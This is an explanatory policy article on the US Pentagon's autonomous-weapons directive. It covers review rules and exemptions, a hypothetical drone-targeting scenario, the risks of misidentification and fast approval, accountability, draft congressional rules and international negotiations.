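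The official may have been describing military practice. Just Security infers that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. If so, the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive's basic rule.

An autonomous weapon must normally pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts, that it stays within set limits of time and area, and that its operators are properly trained. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need but cannot waive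 the separate legal review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or mass attack. They may select objects such as missiles and drones, but not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way.
- Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

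The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed vehicles. It also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review, which could matter to the Army soon. A soldier has to authorise fire from the counter-drone guns on the breaching trucks at Fort Bragg, but the Army could probably let the guns fire automatically under supervision without that review.

Very little is public about how the reviews work in practice. As of March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, no weapon had needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either the services were not building such weapons or they were designing them to fit the exemptions. Officials have since declined to give details.

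### How the rules apply to the Army's units

The directive does not cover uncrewed supply boats, which raise questions of safety at sea, as long as they are unarmed. It does not cover unarmed surveillance aircraft either, but their mistakes can kill. If an aircraft's software labels a bus as a rocket launcher and passes the position to a missile unit, a missile that works correctly may hit the bus. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to missile as a weapon system. That would close this gap, but it could also bring much ordinary software into a review meant for weapons.

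Mine clearing falls somewhere in between. A line charge is an explosive, but soldiers aim it at a strip of ground, and their main duty is to make sure nobody is standing there. Once engineers mount a machine gun on a breaching robot to suppress the defenders, the directive applies to the gun.

In the fires unit, an attack drone that searches for its own targets poses many new problems, while a self-driving launcher that fires at coordinates an officer chose poses few. The paired helicopters should be simpler because a pilot aims the weapon. Armed reconnaissance is probably the hardest case, because hills or jamming may block the radio just as the robot comes under fire, and nobody could then answer its request to shoot back.

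Neither Vincent's report of Hegseth's Quantico speech nor her article on the memo of 30 November mentions human approval of attacks. The two articles are not enough to determine whether Telle's order of 1 October or the officials' remarks at the AUSA Annual Meeting addressed such approval.

### A drone finds a truck

Suppose an officer in a fires unit sends an attack drone to search a valley for enemy rocket launchers. The officer has already decided what the drone may look for, where, and for how long. The drone's camera picks up a vehicle under some trees. Its software compares the shape with the images it was trained on, labels the vehicle a rocket launcher and proposes an attack.

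The officer's part could now take one of three forms.

When an officer must approve the attack, the drone sends its pictures and waits. The officer checks the label, looks for civilians and friendly troops nearby, and approves or refuses the attack. A drone used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon. If jamming cuts the link before the officer answers, the directive does not allow the drone to pick a target on its own. If the link fails after approval, the drone can finish the attack alone.

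Under *supervision*, the drone notifies the officer that it will attack in 20 seconds unless the officer stops it. The officer sees the same pictures, but silence now counts as consent. If the link is jammed, silence may only mean that the message never arrived, so the designers have to decide in advance whether a drone without a link attacks or breaks off. Because this drone hunts vehicles instead of defending something, it would need a senior review.

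The officer launches the drone with permission to attack any rocket launcher it finds within the hour, and nobody checks the target before the drone strikes. The directive permits this in principle after a senior review. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly works this way.

During a mission, it can become unclear whether a human has approved a particular target. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so each one could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres. An officer selected "a particular formation of enemy tanks", which the directive gives as an example of a specific target group. It is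 unclear whether that selection still covers a lone tank behind a barn, or whether the drones would be choosing the target themselves.

### Misidentified targets

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the risk of misidentification. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into hitting civilians in an allied country so that that country's government would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

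Even accurate software can produce many false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose the valley contains 10 rocket launchers and 200 ordinary trucks. The software recognises 9 of the launchers but mistakes 10 of the trucks (5 per cent) for launchers. It then proposes 19 attacks, and 10 of them would hit the wrong vehicle. These figures are invented, but any search for a few military vehicles among many civilian ones has the same problem.

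The best military reply is that people make these mistakes too, often for reasons that don't affect a machine. A frightened soldier who sees a truck approaching may have to shoot or risk dying. A robot can wait for a better look, because the Army loses only a robot if the truck turns out to be hostile. The White House claims more broadly in NSPM-11 that AI can allow precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields.

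That reply depends on good testing, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human approval is also not enough if the officer relies on the same bad information as the system. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. An officer who checked the target against the same data would have approved it.

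### Too little time to review

Critics warned at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer would then formally approve each attack but in practice trust the software.

NOTUS writes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. At that rate, having one person carefully check each attack for half an hour would require about 21 people on duty at all times.

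Military planners can answer that they have to keep up with the enemy. The soldiers with the gun trucks at Fort Bragg have only seconds to stop an attack drone, and a crew that stops to discuss each shot may not survive. Jamming strengthens the argument, because a unit whose radio is jammed can't use a weapon that needs permission by radio. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must account for what adversaries are introducing.

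This argument is convincing for defence against drones and missiles, which is why the directive already exempts much of it. It is weaker for attacks on vehicles, because the attacker usually has more choice about when to strike. A rocket launcher may drive off within minutes, but an officer can look at a picture in one minute. Jamming is a harder problem. If the drone finds its target after flying into a jammed area, nobody can approve the attack, and the Army has to choose between letting the drone attack without approval and letting the launcher escape. In armed reconnaissance, that choice could come up every day.

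### Unclear responsibility

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. If a drone kills a family in a truck, the officer may have reason to blame the software, and the programmer may have reason to blame the officer.

The Pentagon says a person is always responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command". Armies already hold commanders responsible for artillery shells, which nobody can call back once fired. NSPM-11 also has an accountability clause, but it makes commanders answer for obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not deal specifically with unlawful killing.

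Assigning responsibility in advance is easier than proving fault afterwards. The officer who approved the tank formation as a target may have acted properly on what was known at the time, and the mistake may have occurred in the software 20 minutes later. Stored pictures and a record of why the drone chose its target would help investigators. Tight limits on time and area would help more, because they keep the outcome closer to what the officer approved.

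Some critics would object even if the software never made a mistake. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Supporters of the weapons can reply that a government also has a duty to its own soldiers, but that does not answer Gallego's point, because fewer American casualties might make a war easier to start.

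Companies have tried to set their own limits. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected the condition. The rejection suggests that the Pentagon doesn't want a supplier to set the limits. NSPM-11 later made that policy by barring companies from disabling AI that troops depend on. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of that. With company limits gone, restrictions on autonomous weapons depend more on the directive and Congress.

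### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June, includes rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would write the human judgment standard and the existing reviews into law, so a defense secretary could no longer drop them by changing a directive. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

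The draft is more specific than the directive about what "judgment" requires in practice. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let operators supervise, stop and manually control them. They would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Manual control could be the hardest requirement for an armed reconnaissance robot to meet, because a soldier cannot take over by radio when the enemy is jamming the signal. The Army might have to design the robot to stop shooting whenever it loses contact.

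The rules would apply to the Army's units only if they remain in the bill that both chambers pass and the President signs. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which improves its chances. The text would still allow lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### The international talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An expert group was still working on a draft text in 2025, and governments met again in Geneva in March 2026. The United Nations had set 2026 as its target for a binding agreement. Progress is slow because members decide by consensus, which lets a single country block a text, and because they still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

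A growing number of countries want to regulate or ban armed autonomous systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But some American defence leaders say the United States may have to build them if its competitors do.

The newest commitment came from outside those talks. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An agreement between the two countries most likely to build these weapons in large numbers could matter a great deal, but "involved" could describe either an officer who approves each attack or one who launched a drone an hour earlier and never saw its target.
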